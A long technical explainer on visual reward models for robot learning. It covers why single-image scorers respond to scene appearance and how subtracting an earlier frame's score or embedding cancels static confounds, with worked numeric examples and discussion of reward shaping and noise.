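# Comparing two frames in visual reward models to cancel what stays the same in the scene

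## Why a reward model that sees one image can score the scene instead of the task

A visual reward model takes camera images, usually with a written instruction, and outputs a number that measures how well a robot is doing. Engineers use the number in reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error to prefer the actions that bring more reward. They also use it to pick the best of several recorded attempts, or to check whether an attempt has succeeded. In a simulator, none of this needs a camera, because the software holds the exact position of every object and a programmer can write the reward as a formula over those positions. In a real kitchen, no software holds those positions, but a camera is a cheap way to observe the scene.

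Suppose a robot is told to "open the drawer" in two different kitchens. The first has white cabinets, strong daylight, and a camera looking down from above the worktop. The second has dark oak cabinets, a single lamp, and a lower camera. A useful reward model should give a shut drawer a low score and an open drawer a high one in both kitchens, and a shut drawer in the white kitchen should never outscore an open drawer in the oak one.

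A *single-image scorer* can easily fail that last requirement. Its score depends only on the current image and the task description, so anything visible, including the colour of the cabinets, can change the score. A feature that affects the score but has no bearing on the task is a confound. If it stays fixed between two frames of the same episode (one attempt, from start to finish), it is a *static confound*, such as the oak, the height of the camera or the pattern on the tiles. If it changes between the two frames, it is a *time-varying confound*, such as a person walking past or the arm's shadow sliding over the cabinet. The kind of confound can depend on the time between the frames, since daylight is static over ten seconds but time-varying over an afternoon. When a confound raises the score although the drawer has not moved, the robot receives *false credit*.

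A *two-frame scorer* also takes an earlier image from the same episode, often the first, as a *reference frame*. Under favourable conditions, comparing the two images cancels whatever they share. Whether the second frame is worth adding depends on how badly a scorer does with only one.

### What a frozen encoder responds to

The simplest single-image scorers use an existing vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes both images and text, without training it further. The usual choice has been CLIP, from 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and both lists have the same number of entries so they can be compared. Training on a large collection of captioned pictures moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other pictures' captions. To get a reward, an engineer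 encodes the instruction once and each camera image as it arrives, scales both embeddings to length one, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result, called the cosine similarity, is high when the picture and the sentence would plausibly have appeared together on a web page.

That is also the weakness, because a caption may mention the drawer, the oak, the lamp or the style of the room, and the image embedding has to represent all of them. The similarity score gives no special weight to the drawer, which fills a small part of the picture and moves by perhaps thirty centimetres while the rest of the kitchen stays still.

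How much harm this does depends on how the scene affects the score. If the oak kitchen lowers every score by the same amount, a robot that trains only there, in episodes of fixed length, can still learn the best course of action, because the shift lowers the total reward of every course of action equally. The shift becomes a problem when someone applies a success threshold set in the white kitchen to the oak one, or ranks recordings from both. The scene can also change how much the score rises as the drawer opens, which gives even a robot that never leaves the room a poor signal to learn from.

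An experiment in simulation suggests that this second kind of harm is real. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP similarity as the only reward for a simulated humanoid robot, a method they called VLM-RM. For one task, the prompt was "a humanoid robot kneeling", and an episode counted as a success if one author judged that the robot held the pose for at least half of the time. With the simulator's original colours and camera, 36% of episodes succeeded. More realistic colours for the robot and the background raised the success rate to 91%. It reached 100% when the researchers also moved the camera to a fixed position angled slightly down at the robot.

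The camera result is ambiguous because the original camera moved with the robot and could hide the posture being scored. The colour result is harder to explain away. The colours had nothing to do with kneeling and stayed the same throughout each fixed-length episode. If they had only added a constant to the reward, the best behaviour should not have changed, so they must have altered the reward's shape. A smaller test in the same paper also suggests that a scene's appearance can do this. In MountainCar, a standard toy problem in which a car has to climb a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the CLIP reward against the car's position. On the plain line drawing, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was ragged elsewhere, and no agent learned the task from it. When they added realistic textures to the hill and the car, agents solved the task every time under most settings. They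 explain that CLIP was trained on photographs and works poorly on images unlike them. If so, part of the problem is an unfamiliar image style, which is a broader problem than interference from particular objects in the scene, such as a cabinet.

These 2023 results came with a prediction that larger models would do better. The experiments supported it, since only the largest of four CLIP models taught the robot to kneel and the other three scored 0%. In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) used a newer and very large encoder, PE-Core-bigG, to score a simulated arm picking up a cube. They still painted the cube a saturated red, gave the table a wooden surface, turned the background grey and tuned the lighting, because pretrained models work poorly on the simulator's raw images. They also scored a single moment from six cameras and used the average as the training reward. The scores differed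 substantially between views, even though the cube and gripper were in the same state. Some of that difference is legitimate, since a gripper can block the view of a cube, but some comes only from camera position.

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took CLIP image embeddings from five simulated manipulation tasks, each filmed from three viewpoints, and projected them onto a two-dimensional map that keeps similar embeddings close together. The points clustered by viewpoint rather than by task. Such a map is only qualitative evidence, and this one covers the original CLIP, not the latest encoders, but the clustering is what one would expect if the camera's position affects the embedding more than what the robot is doing. *MARVL* then retrained the image encoder on 500 images from several viewpoints, with an objective that separates scene from view, and the points clustered by task instead.

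### What a classifier learns from pictures of success

An engineer who distrusts a borrowed similarity measure can instead train a scorer by fitting a classifier to tell images of open drawers from images of shut ones. The classifier will use any feature that separates the two groups. If most of the successes come from the white kitchen and most of the failures from the oak one, cabinet colour predicts success well and is far easier to learn than the position of a drawer front. The same problem can arise in a single kitchen, because successes often come from human demonstrations filmed in one session, and failures from the robot's own attempts weeks later, when the gripper has scratches and a mug has moved.

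*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) documents this in detail for adversarial imitation, in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's recordings from the robot's attempts. The robot earns more reward the more its images pass for the expert's. At first the discriminator can rely on behaviour, since the expert lifts the block and the robot does not. As the robot improves, its behaviour looks more like the expert's, so the discriminator has to rely on whatever other differences remain between their images, and the reward becomes less informative.

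The paper's clearest case was a simulated arm that had to lift a red block, with 100 human demonstrations to learn from and a maximum reward of 200 per episode. A strong version of the standard method reached about 165. It already cut the robot's episodes short once they began to look successful, so that success stayed rare in the robot's data. When two blocks of other colours that played no part in the task, called *distractors*, were added, the standard method's reward fell to about 30. According to the paper, the discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise an expert recording whatever the arm was doing.

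Two checks support that interpretation. When the researchers started the robot's training episodes from the same block positions as the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer distinguished the two, the standard method did much better. And when they showed the discriminator 25 demonstrations it had not trained on, it classified them as the robot's, although a human had performed them all. Ordinary remedies for overfitting do not solve this problem, because the discriminator needs block positions to reward lifting the red block and so cannot ignore positions altogether.

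The same paper proposes a remedy called TRAIL, which uses the first ten frames of each episode. Almost no task behaviour has taken place by then, whether a human or the robot is in control, so any difference between the two sets of early frames must be irrelevant to the task. In the drawer case, demonstrations and attempts all open with a shut drawer, so a network that can tell them apart must be relying on differences between the kitchens. During training, TRAIL tests the discriminator on these early frames. Whenever the discriminator classifies half or more of them correctly, TRAIL reverses its training signal on them so that it unlearns the distinction. TRAIL reached a reward of about 180 with the distractors in place. It also solved the lifting task when the expert's gripper was a different colour from the robot's, a change that hurt the standard method. All these runs also randomly varied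 the brightness, contrast, cropping and rotation of the training images. Without these variations, TRAIL's reward with distractors dropped to about 10.

TRAIL already used the idea behind two-frame scoring, that an early frame records the scene before work on the task changes it, but only in training. The trained discriminator still scored each image alone, so a kitchen that appeared in neither set of early frames could still mislead it. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, a follow-up on the same failure, notes that engineers typically pool demonstrations from several sources into one dataset, which is how two kitchens end up in one training set without anyone planning it.

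The 2019 networks learned from scratch on 100 demonstrations, with images 64 pixels wide. Later reward models start from encoders, or whole reward models, already trained on large collections of robot recordings. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models, naming LIV, VLC, ReWiND and SARM, still overfit to appearance and mis-score images that look different but mean the same thing. The paper introduces a rival method, so its claim needs independent measurement.

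Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from a real robot in *Progress-Guided Diffusion Policy for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation*. Their system, ProgressVLA, includes an estimator that rates a task's progress from 0 to 1. They compared a version trained only on their own robot's data with one first trained on a large public collection. Both versions scored expert demonstrations in the original scene and in the same scene with a desk lamp added. The table gives the correlation between the estimate and elapsed time, which stands in for progress. It also gives the share of demonstrations in which the estimate passed 0.9 at some point in the last ten or so steps, as it should when the task is done.

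| Estimator | Correlation, original scene | Correlation, with lamp | Completion registered, original scene | Completion registered, with lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own robot's data only | 0.912 | 0.809 | 53.8% | 3.6% |
| Large collection first | 0.977 | 0.953 | 82.1% | 80.8% |

A lamp thus nearly eliminated the narrow version's ability to register a finished task, while the broadly trained version hardly changed. The correlation fell much less than the completion figure, so the narrow version's estimate still rose during the task but stopped short of the top. The published progress curves also show this, with the broad version's climbing smoothly and the narrow version's rising more slowly to a plateau. However, the lighting test has only one curve per version, and both come from the same recording of a robot stacking bowls. The averages in the table come from what Yan and colleagues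 call "a small set" of demonstrations, and they do not say how many.

This experiment is harder to use as evidence against single-image scorers because its estimator receives two images, the first frame of the episode and the current one. The estimator can be called a *learned comparator*, a network that takes both images but has no subtraction built in. The lamp was part of the scene in which the team recorded those demonstrations, so the first frame presumably showed its light too. The narrow version therefore had the means to discount the lamp but had not learned to. Access to an earlier frame does not by itself remove a static confound, and in this experiment most of the improvement came from broad training.

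### Describing the ordinary state in words

If the similarity score responds to the whole picture, a simpler option than adding a second image might be to tell the model in words what the picture looks like before anything has happened, and count only what goes beyond that description. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, called *goal-baseline regularization*.

It needs two sentences. For the drawer, the goal text could be "an open kitchen drawer" and the baseline text "a kitchen drawer". (For the humanoid they were "a humanoid robot kneeling" and "a humanoid robot".) The text encoder turns them into embeddings g and b, the image encoder turns the current camera image into s, and all three are scaled to length one. Now draw a straight line through b and g. Its direction stands for the change from the ordinary state to the finished task. Let p be the point on this line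 that lies nearest to s. The method moves the image embedding part of the way from s towards p, and scores the result by its distance from the goal:

R = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the embedding moves. At α = 0 it stays put, and because s and g have length one the formula reduces to plain cosine similarity. At α = 1 only the position along the line counts. What happens in between is easier to see after applying Pythagoras, since the step from s to p is at right angles to the line:

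R = 1 − ½ [ ‖p − g‖² + (1 − α)² ‖s − p‖² ]

The first term is the remaining distance to the goal along the line. The second is the image's distance from the line, which should reflect most of the kitchen's contribution. The second term's weight shrinks quickly as α increases. At α = 0.9, the value Ateş and colleagues chose for the same projection in 2026, it is a hundredth of its original weight. Invented figures for the two kitchens show the effect and how it can fail.

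| Image | Squared distance to goal along the line | Squared distance from the line | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White kitchen, drawer shut | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Oak kitchen, drawer open | 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Oak kitchen, drawer open, but oak also shifts the image along the line | 0.12 | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

Plain similarity scores the shut drawer in the white kitchen higher than the open one in the oak kitchen. The projection corrects this error as long as the oak affects only the distance from the line. If dark cabinets also shift the image away from "open" along the line, as in the last row, the error remains at any α, because the method keeps everything in that direction, whatever its cause.

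The projection's measured benefit is modest. To compare rewards without training a robot on each, Rocamonde and colleagues used EPIC distance, which for a task with a clear goal state depends on how well the reward correlates with human labels of "goal reached" and "not reached". On kneeling, the projection brought the reward closer to the labels for all four sizes of CLIP, and it helped the small models most. In MountainCar, it smoothed the reward once the textures were in place. But the humanoid successes came without the projection (α = 0). On the three humanoid tasks that had gone badly, α = 0.2 performed about as well as no projection, and larger values did worse. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that large models may benefit less from it, or that the gain is too small to show up in the trained robot's behaviour. They also warn that the direction between two short sentences may miss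 part of what matters for the task, which is why they don't set α to 1.

The baseline sentence also limits the method. "A kitchen drawer" fits both the white kitchen and the oak one, so the method has the same starting point for both, although their images start from different places. A longer sentence could mention the oak and the lamp, but it would still not specify the camera angle or where the light falls on the drawer front, and somebody would have to write a new one for every room. The first frame of the episode shows all of this without a description. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the start image as the baseline on the image side. They subtract its embedding from the current one, project the difference onto the direction from the start image to a goal image, and add the start embedding back. When they removed the projection, the robot still eventually solved the tasks, but much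 more slowly. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the start image, because their method also projects the text embeddings.

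## What subtracting an earlier frame removes, and when

Zhou and colleagues subtract the start image's embedding and score what remains. An engineer can instead leave the embeddings unchanged, score the episode's first image and the current image with the same model, and subtract the first score from the current one. A little algebra is enough to work out what this *score difference* removes.

Suppose that the score y of the image at time t is a sum of three parts:

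yₜ = pₜ + c + eₜ

The part pₜ depends on how far the task has got. The part c comes from the scene, which means the oak, the lamp and the height of the camera. The rest, eₜ, is noise that differs from frame to frame, such as sensor grain or a slight tremor of the camera. The first image's score is y₀ = p₀ + c + e₀, and subtracting it gives

yₜ − y₀ = (pₜ − p₀) + (eₜ − e₀)

The scene part has gone completely, and nobody had to measure it or even list what it consisted of.

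The derivation assumes that the scene's contribution adds to the task's contribution without altering it, that the scene's contribution is the same in both frames, and that the same scorer, with the same instruction and image cropping, produces both scores. The scene only has to match at the moments the two frames are taken, so a person who walks through the kitchen between them does not affect the result.

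The subtraction also removes p₀, the part of the score due to the task's starting state. A drawer that was open from the beginning therefore scores zero, the same as a drawer that stayed shut. The score difference measures change, so it reflects achievement only if all episodes start from the same state.

### The drawer in two kitchens

The table uses an invented scorer whose output is 0.8 × task + 0.6 × scene. The task value runs from 0 for a shut drawer to 1 for a fully open one, and the scene value represents how much the room's appearance raises the score. The white kitchen has a scene value of 0.9 and the oak kitchen 0.1. Every episode starts with the drawer shut. The first two rows satisfy all three assumptions, and each of the other rows violates one.

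| Case | First frame | Current frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White kitchen, drawer still shut | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Oak kitchen, drawer halfway out | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Oak kitchen in dim light, drawer halfway out | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Oak kitchen, drawer still shut, lamp now on | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| White kitchen, drawer still shut, scorer updated | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

On the current frame alone, the shut drawer in the white kitchen scores 0.54 and the half-open drawer in the oak kitchen scores 0.46, which is the wrong order. Subtracting the earlier frame gives 0 for the shut drawer and 0.40 for the half-open one, which corrects the order.

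The dim light is a static confound because it is present in both frames, but its effect is not additive. It halves the scorer's response to the drawer from 0.8 to 0.4, so opening the drawer halfway now earns the same reward as opening it a quarter of the way in good light. The narrowly trained estimator of Yan and colleagues fell short in a similar way when there was a desk lamp in the scene.

Additivity probably fails often. Cosine similarity scales each embedding to length one, so even if an encoder represented the drawer and the kitchen as separate terms of a sum, the drawer's contribution to the result would depend on the size of the kitchen's term. Additivity also fails for classifiers that output a probability. Suppose that opening the drawer always adds 2 to the classifier's log-odds, which its last step converts to a probability. In a kitchen where the shut drawer starts at log-odds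 of 0, the probability rises by 0.38. In one where it starts at 3, the probability starts at 0.95 and rises by only 0.04. For these classifiers, subtracting log-odds instead of probabilities avoids the problem.

Even without additivity, the difference is zero when nothing has changed, because a deterministic scorer always gives the same picture the same score. The difference also has the right sign if, in a given scene, the score always rises as the drawer opens. Additivity makes the *size* of a difference comparable from one kitchen to the next, which is necessary for a success threshold but may not be for a simple progress check.

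The lamp raises the scene value by 0.6 after the first frame, so the scene is no longer constant, and the shut drawer gets 0.36 of false credit, nearly as much as a drawer that is halfway open. A lamp can also hide real progress. If it goes off while the drawer opens halfway, the difference is only 0.04.

In the last row, the weight on the scene changes from 0.6 to 0.7 between the two scores. This can happen because some reward models, such as the discriminators in adversarial imitation, keep training while the robot does. A first-frame score saved at the start of an episode then comes from an older network than the current score. Saving the first image instead, and scoring both frames with the latest network, avoids the problem. The same problem can occur in software that rescales scores with running averages.

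### The same subtraction in economics

Economists have long used this subtraction, which they call the first-difference estimator, on *panel data*, which follow the same people, firms or cities over several years. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Pooling Cross Sections across Time* introduces it with data on crime and unemployment in 46 American cities in 1982 and 1987. In the 1987 data alone, each extra percentage point of unemployment goes with 4.16 fewer crimes per 1,000 people. Pooling both years gives 0.43 more crimes, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Relating each city's change in crime to its change in unemployment gives 2.22 more crimes per percentage point, which is statistically significant.

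The cities correspond to kitchens, unemployment to the drawer's position and the crime rate to the score. A city's geography, history and way of recording crimes are roughly constant over five years, so they drop out of the difference. The method is useful because it works even when these fixed traits are correlated with unemployment. Similarly, a reward model can be fitted to changes even when most successes in the dataset come from the white kitchen, a pattern that misleads a single-image classifier.

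Wooldridge requires that whatever else changes between the two dates be uncorrelated with the change under study. A city that steps up law enforcement just as its unemployment falls violates this condition, which also applies to robots. In a kitchen, a lamp that comes on at random moments adds noise to the training data, but its effect averages out with enough data. The arm's shadow is a bigger problem because it falls across the cabinet whenever the arm pulls the drawer, so a model trained on such pairs can learn to reward the shadow.

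Differencing also discards information. It cannot estimate the effect of anything that never changes, and it does poorly with things that seldom change. In another of Wooldridge's examples, 183 of 239 adults had as much education in 1981 as in 1975, so the data could show little about how education affects the amount people sleep. Similarly, pairs of frames in which the drawer doesn't move don't show how much reward opening it should get, although they can still teach a model to ignore other changes.

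### Within one episode and between episodes

The first frame's score is constant within an episode, so subtracting it lowers every score by the same amount. A drawer 60% open still scores higher than one 50% open by the same margin, and a spurious peak in the score stays where it was. The subtraction would therefore not have smoothed the ragged MountainCar reward that Rocamonde and colleagues plotted, or helped their humanoid in its original colours.

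Subtracting an earlier frame helps when comparing scores from different scenes. A success threshold of 0.5 on the single-image scores above would pass the shut drawer in the white kitchen and reject the half-open one in the oak kitchen, while a threshold of 0.3 on the differences gets both right. Subtraction helps in the same way when ranking recorded attempts from several kitchens or fitting one model to data from all of them. A robot that trains in many kitchens at once may also learn faster, because differences between kitchens that its actions can't affect no longer change its total reward.

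Shifting every reward by the same amount leaves the best behaviour unchanged when episodes have a fixed length, but can change it when the robot's actions determine how long an episode lasts. Lowering the reward by 0.54 per step reduces the total by 54 over 100 steps, but by less than 11 over 20. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal behaviour in tasks that have an end state.

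The sign of the rewards determines which way the incentive shifts. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied this in adversarial imitation, where one common reward formula is never negative and so acts as a bonus for surviving, while another is never positive and so encourages the robot to end the episode early. In the paper's smallest example, the expert goes from one state to a second and then to the goal. An agent with the non-negative reward can step back from the second state, collect the reward for the first move again, and then finish. If future rewards shrink by 1% per step, this detour increases the total reward unless the first move's reward is less than about 2% of the final move's. With a perfectly trained discriminator, the first move's reward would be about 63% of the final move's.

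*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* found the same pattern in experiments.

That 2020 paper reports that agents with positive rewards ran every episode to the time limit and never learned the task. In a task with several ways to end an episode, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes but succeeded in fewer of them.

Suppose we use the invented scorer in the white kitchen, where an episode ends when the drawer is fully open or after 100 steps, and the robot can open the drawer by 5% per step. The table gives the total reward for three behaviours under three ways of giving reward.

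| Behaviour | Single-image score at every step | Score minus first-frame score at every step | Change since the previous frame at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the drawer shut for 100 steps | 54.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open it fully in 20 steps, which ends the episode | 19.2 | 8.4 | 0.80 |
| Open it to 95% and hold it there until step 100 | 123.2 | 69.2 | 0.76 |

With the single-image score, doing nothing earns more reward than finishing the task. Subtracting the first frame's score corrects that, but the robot still does best by stopping just short of success and collecting reward until time runs out. An engineer can prevent this by fixing the episode's length, by giving the difference as reward only once, at the end, or by adding a large enough reward for finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that finishing has a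 value. The last column of the table shows another solution.

### Paying for each step's change

In the last column, the reference frame is the previous frame, and the robot earns yₜ₊₁ − yₜ at each step. Over an episode of n steps these rewards *telescope*: each intermediate score enters once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (yₙ − yₙ₋₁) = yₙ − y₀

The total reward depends only on the first and last frames, so holding the drawer at 95% adds nothing, and neither does repeatedly opening and shutting it. *DecisionNCE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to judge a whole video clip from those two frames.

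This holds only if the negative rewards are kept. Setting them to zero avoids punishing a robot for a brief setback, but it also lets the robot collect reward repeatedly by opening the drawer halfway for 0.40 and closing it with no penalty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) prove in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that with such clipping, every closed loop earns half the total size of its increases and decreases. They also tested a non-telescoping bonus of this kind on simulated agents navigating a grid, and no agent learned the task in 20 runs.

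Clipping also creates false reward when the score is noisy, because it keeps upward errors and discards downward ones. If the noise in each frame is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, a drawer that never moves earns about 0.056 per step on average. Over 100 steps that adds up to 5.6, seven times the reward for opening the drawer completely.

Telescoping is also exact only when rewards are added without discounting. Most learning algorithms discount, multiplying a reward by a factor γ, typically 0.99, for each step of delay. With discounting, a loop earns a little because the gain comes before the loss. In the drawer example, the loop still earns less than opening the drawer halfway and leaving it there.

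### How this differs from potential-based shaping

A difference between successive scores looks much like *potential-based reward shaping*, and it is easy to claim the guarantees of one for the other. Shaping starts from a task that already has a reward, often a single payment on success, and adds hints that make it easier to learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of such hints to their form. If Φ(s) is any number attached to a state s, called its potential, the safe form for a move from s to s′ is

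F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discounted sum of these hints over an episode is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If every end state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change that term, so the best behaviour is the same with or without the hints. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical result assumes a potential that stays the same over time. Müller and Kudenko cite a later result that extends it to potentials that change.

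The guarantee protects a separate task reward, which many robots that learn from a visual reward model don't have. If the shaping term were the only reward and the potential at the end were zero, every behaviour would earn exactly −Φ(s₀), so the robot would have no incentive to open the drawer. Plain differences do provide an incentive, because the last frame's score stays in the sum. But learning the task then depends on that score being right, which no theorem about shaping guarantees.

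The two also treat a static confound differently. For any step that does not end the episode, the plain difference splits into a shaping term and a remainder:

yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = (γyₜ₊₁ − yₜ) + (1 − γ)yₜ₊₁

Each piece on the right includes a contribution from the scene, which cancels only when the pieces are added. Using a single-image score as the potential gives only the first piece. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that a constant c in the potential then lowers the reward by (1 − γ)c on every ordinary step and by c on the step that ends the episode. This doesn't change the best behaviour, but individual rewards affect a learner long before it finds that behaviour.

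In the white kitchen c is 0.54, so with γ = 0.99 the deduction is about 0.005 per step, which is enough to make the hint negative when progress is slow. Müller and Kudenko show that with a positive potential, any improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential gets a negative hint. If the drawer travels 30 centimetres, a robot that starts with it shut has to open it by more than 2 millimetres per step to get a positive hint in the white kitchen, while a quarter of a millimetre is enough in the oak kitchen.

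The final step is worse. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 for a fully open drawer, and the drawer is 95% open just before the last move. The potential at that point is 1.30 in the white kitchen and 0.82 in the oak one, and the last move subtracts all of it. The robot therefore receives −0.30 for finishing in the white kitchen and +0.18 in the oak one. The penalty only cancels credit the robot received earlier, but a learner whose estimates all start at zero will at first treat the successful move in the white kitchen as a mistake.

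Using the *score difference*, Φ = yₜ − y₀, as the potential removes this problem. The potential before the last move is then 0.76 in both kitchens, and finishing earns +0.24 in both. The guarantee still holds because y₀ is constant within an episode. Since the potential starts at zero, the hints also add up to zero over every episode that reaches an end state.

The practical effect of such offsets is less certain. Müller and Kudenko found that a well-chosen constant in the potential speeds up learning in small simulated tasks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried adding a constant to get agents out of loops, but it did not help. In their experiments the quality of the potential mattered more. In a grid crossed by a line of lava with one gap, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance did no better than no hints. A visual score that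 rises as the gripper nears the handle, but ignores what the robot must do next, could be just as unhelpful.

The engineer also has to choose the potential at the end of an episode. Müller and Kudenko set it to zero, even when the episode ends only because time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential and accept a residue of γⁿ times its final value. That is about 4% after their 324 steps, but it would be 37%, too much to ignore, after 100 steps, a plausible length for a robot's attempt at a drawer.

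### The price in noise

Subtracting the first frame's score also adds that frame's noise. Let s_b be the standard deviation of the scene part of the score across kitchens, and s_e the standard deviation of the noise in a single frame. When single-image scores are compared across kitchens, the variance unrelated to the task is s_b² + s_e². For score differences, it is 2s_e² if the noise in the two frames is independent. Subtraction therefore helps when s_b > s_e and hurts when s_b < s_e.

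The table gives the unwanted variance for a varied set of kitchens and a uniform one, with s_e = 0.10. The last two rows show refinements that follow from the same algebra.

| Score | Varied kitchens, s_b = 0.30 | Similar kitchens, s_b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 0.10 | 0.0125 |
| Minus the first frame's score | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Minus the average score of four opening frames | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
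| Minus the best fraction of the first frame's score | 0.019 | 0.012 |

Subtracting the earlier frame cuts the unwanted variance to a fifth in the varied kitchens but raises it by more than half in the similar ones. A laboratory that tests on one bench under fixed lamps may therefore find that subtraction makes its scores worse, even though the same scorer could still need the earlier frame in people's homes.

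Averaging several frames from before the robot moves is an easy way to reduce the noise that subtraction adds. In the similar kitchens, subtraction breaks even with four frames and helps overall with more, as long as the noise in those frames is independent. Any noise shared by the first and current frames cancels along with the scene. With a single first frame, subtraction breaks even in the similar kitchens when the correlation between the two frames' noise is 0.375.

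The last row subtracts only part of the first score. The best fraction is s_b² / (s_b² + s_e²), which is 0.9 for the varied kitchens and 0.2 for the similar ones. On average, this does at least as well as subtracting all of the first score or none of it, but it no longer cancels the scene part exactly. At a fraction of 0.9, a tenth of each kitchen's scene part stays in the score, and this could be large in a kitchen far more unusual than those used to estimate s_b.

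The first frame's noise shifts all the scores of an episode together, so it does not change their order, but it can keep a whole successful episode below the success threshold. Frame-to-frame rewards are noisy individually. Opening the drawer by 5% changes the invented score by 0.04, while the noise in a single difference has a standard deviation of 0.14, so an individual reward is weak evidence of whether the drawer moved. The total over the episode is much more reliable. As Wooldridge notes, if the original errors are independent, successive differences have a correlation of −0.5, since a frame that scores too high raises one difference and lowers the next by the same amount. After 20 steps the signal has grown to 0.80, while the standard deviation of the total is still 0.14.

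## Choosing where to compare: pixels, embeddings, scores or a learned comparator

An engineer can subtract scores after the model has reduced each image to one number, or subtract earlier, using embeddings or raw pixels. Another option is to use a learned comparator instead of subtracting.

If every stage were linear, subtracting pixels, embeddings or scores would give the same result. Real encoders are far from linear, so the choice of where to subtract affects which static confounds cancel and what new errors appear.

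### Subtracting pixels

The simplest comparison subtracts the earlier image from the later one, pixel by pixel, and passes the result to a scorer. The result is zero wherever the two frames match, so the oak cabinets and the tiles disappear before any network can respond to them. This makes pixel subtraction the most thorough way to remove an unchanged background.

Where something has moved, though, the pixel difference still depends on the room. Suppose the open drawer slides over a patch of floor. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the pale floor of the white kitchen has a value of 220, the brown floor of the oak kitchen 90, and the inside of the drawer 40. The same movement then produces a difference of −180 in the white kitchen and −50 in the oak one. Halving the light in the white kitchen also halves its difference, to −90. Subtracting the logarithms of the pixel values removes the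 effect of the lighting, since ln(40/220) and ln(20/110) are both −1.70. The result still depends on the colour of whatever the drawer covers, however, as the oak kitchen gives −0.81.

Pixel subtraction also reacts to any movement. The robot's arm usually covers more of the picture than the drawer does, a one-pixel camera shift leaves an outline around every object, and automatic exposure can change the whole image. Pretrained encoders are also poorly suited to difference images, which look even less like photographs than the plain simulator graphics on which Rocamonde and colleagues had trouble using CLIP. The method makes most sense with a fixed camera, steady light and a crop showing little besides the drawer front.

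### Subtracting scores or embeddings

The score difference works with an existing scorer, but it removes only what the scene adds to the score. The *embedding difference* subtracts one image embedding from the other, which removes the part common to both images before the comparison with the instruction.

Li and colleagues built both versions in DecisionNCE. Let S be cosine similarity. For a clip that begins with an earlier image and ends with a later one, the two rewards are:

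P = S(later, text) − S(earlier, text)

T = S(later − earlier, text)

Here "later", "earlier" and "text" stand for embeddings. P relies on the assumption that the final image fits the instruction better than the first one. T is based on the idea that an instruction such as "open the drawer" describes a change, so the direction of the embedding's change should match it. Li and colleagues started both variants from CLIP's weights and trained them on EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a set of first-person kitchen videos with short descriptions. They cut clips of random length from the videos and, for each description, raised the reward of its own clip relative to the other clips in the batch.

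The two formulas are almost alike in form but treat the room differently. In a simplified example, an encoder's embeddings have only two numbers, one for the drawer and one for the room, and the instruction's embedding is (1, 0). The last column uses a third formula, which measures how far the embedding has moved along the instruction's direction without dividing by the length of any image embedding.

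| Case | Earlier | Later | P | T | Distance along instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White kitchen, drawer opened fully | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oak kitchen, drawer opened fully | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oak kitchen, drawer opened by a tenth | (0, 3) | (0.1, 3) | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Oak kitchen, drawer still shut, some image noise | (0, 3) | (0.02, 2.99) | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

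P gives the same movement less than half as much reward in the oak kitchen. The room makes the image embedding longer, and P subtracts only after cosine similarity has divided by that length. T avoids this because it subtracts the room out before dividing. T would also cancel a shift that makes one kitchen look more "open" than another, which goal-baseline regularization cannot do.

The drawback is that T ignores the size of the change. A drawer opened by a tenth scores as high as one opened fully, and a shut drawer with a little image noise scores 0.89. If the two embeddings are identical, the cosine is undefined. One advantage of ignoring size is that dim light that halves the encoder's response to the drawer does not affect T, whereas it would halve the distance in the last column.

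That distance keeps the size and removes whatever the room adds. It is the same whether the engineer subtracts scores or embeddings, because P and T differ only in where the normalization happens. Li and colleagues evaluated only P and T and say neither is necessarily the best form, so anyone who wants to use the distance has to test it on their own encoder.

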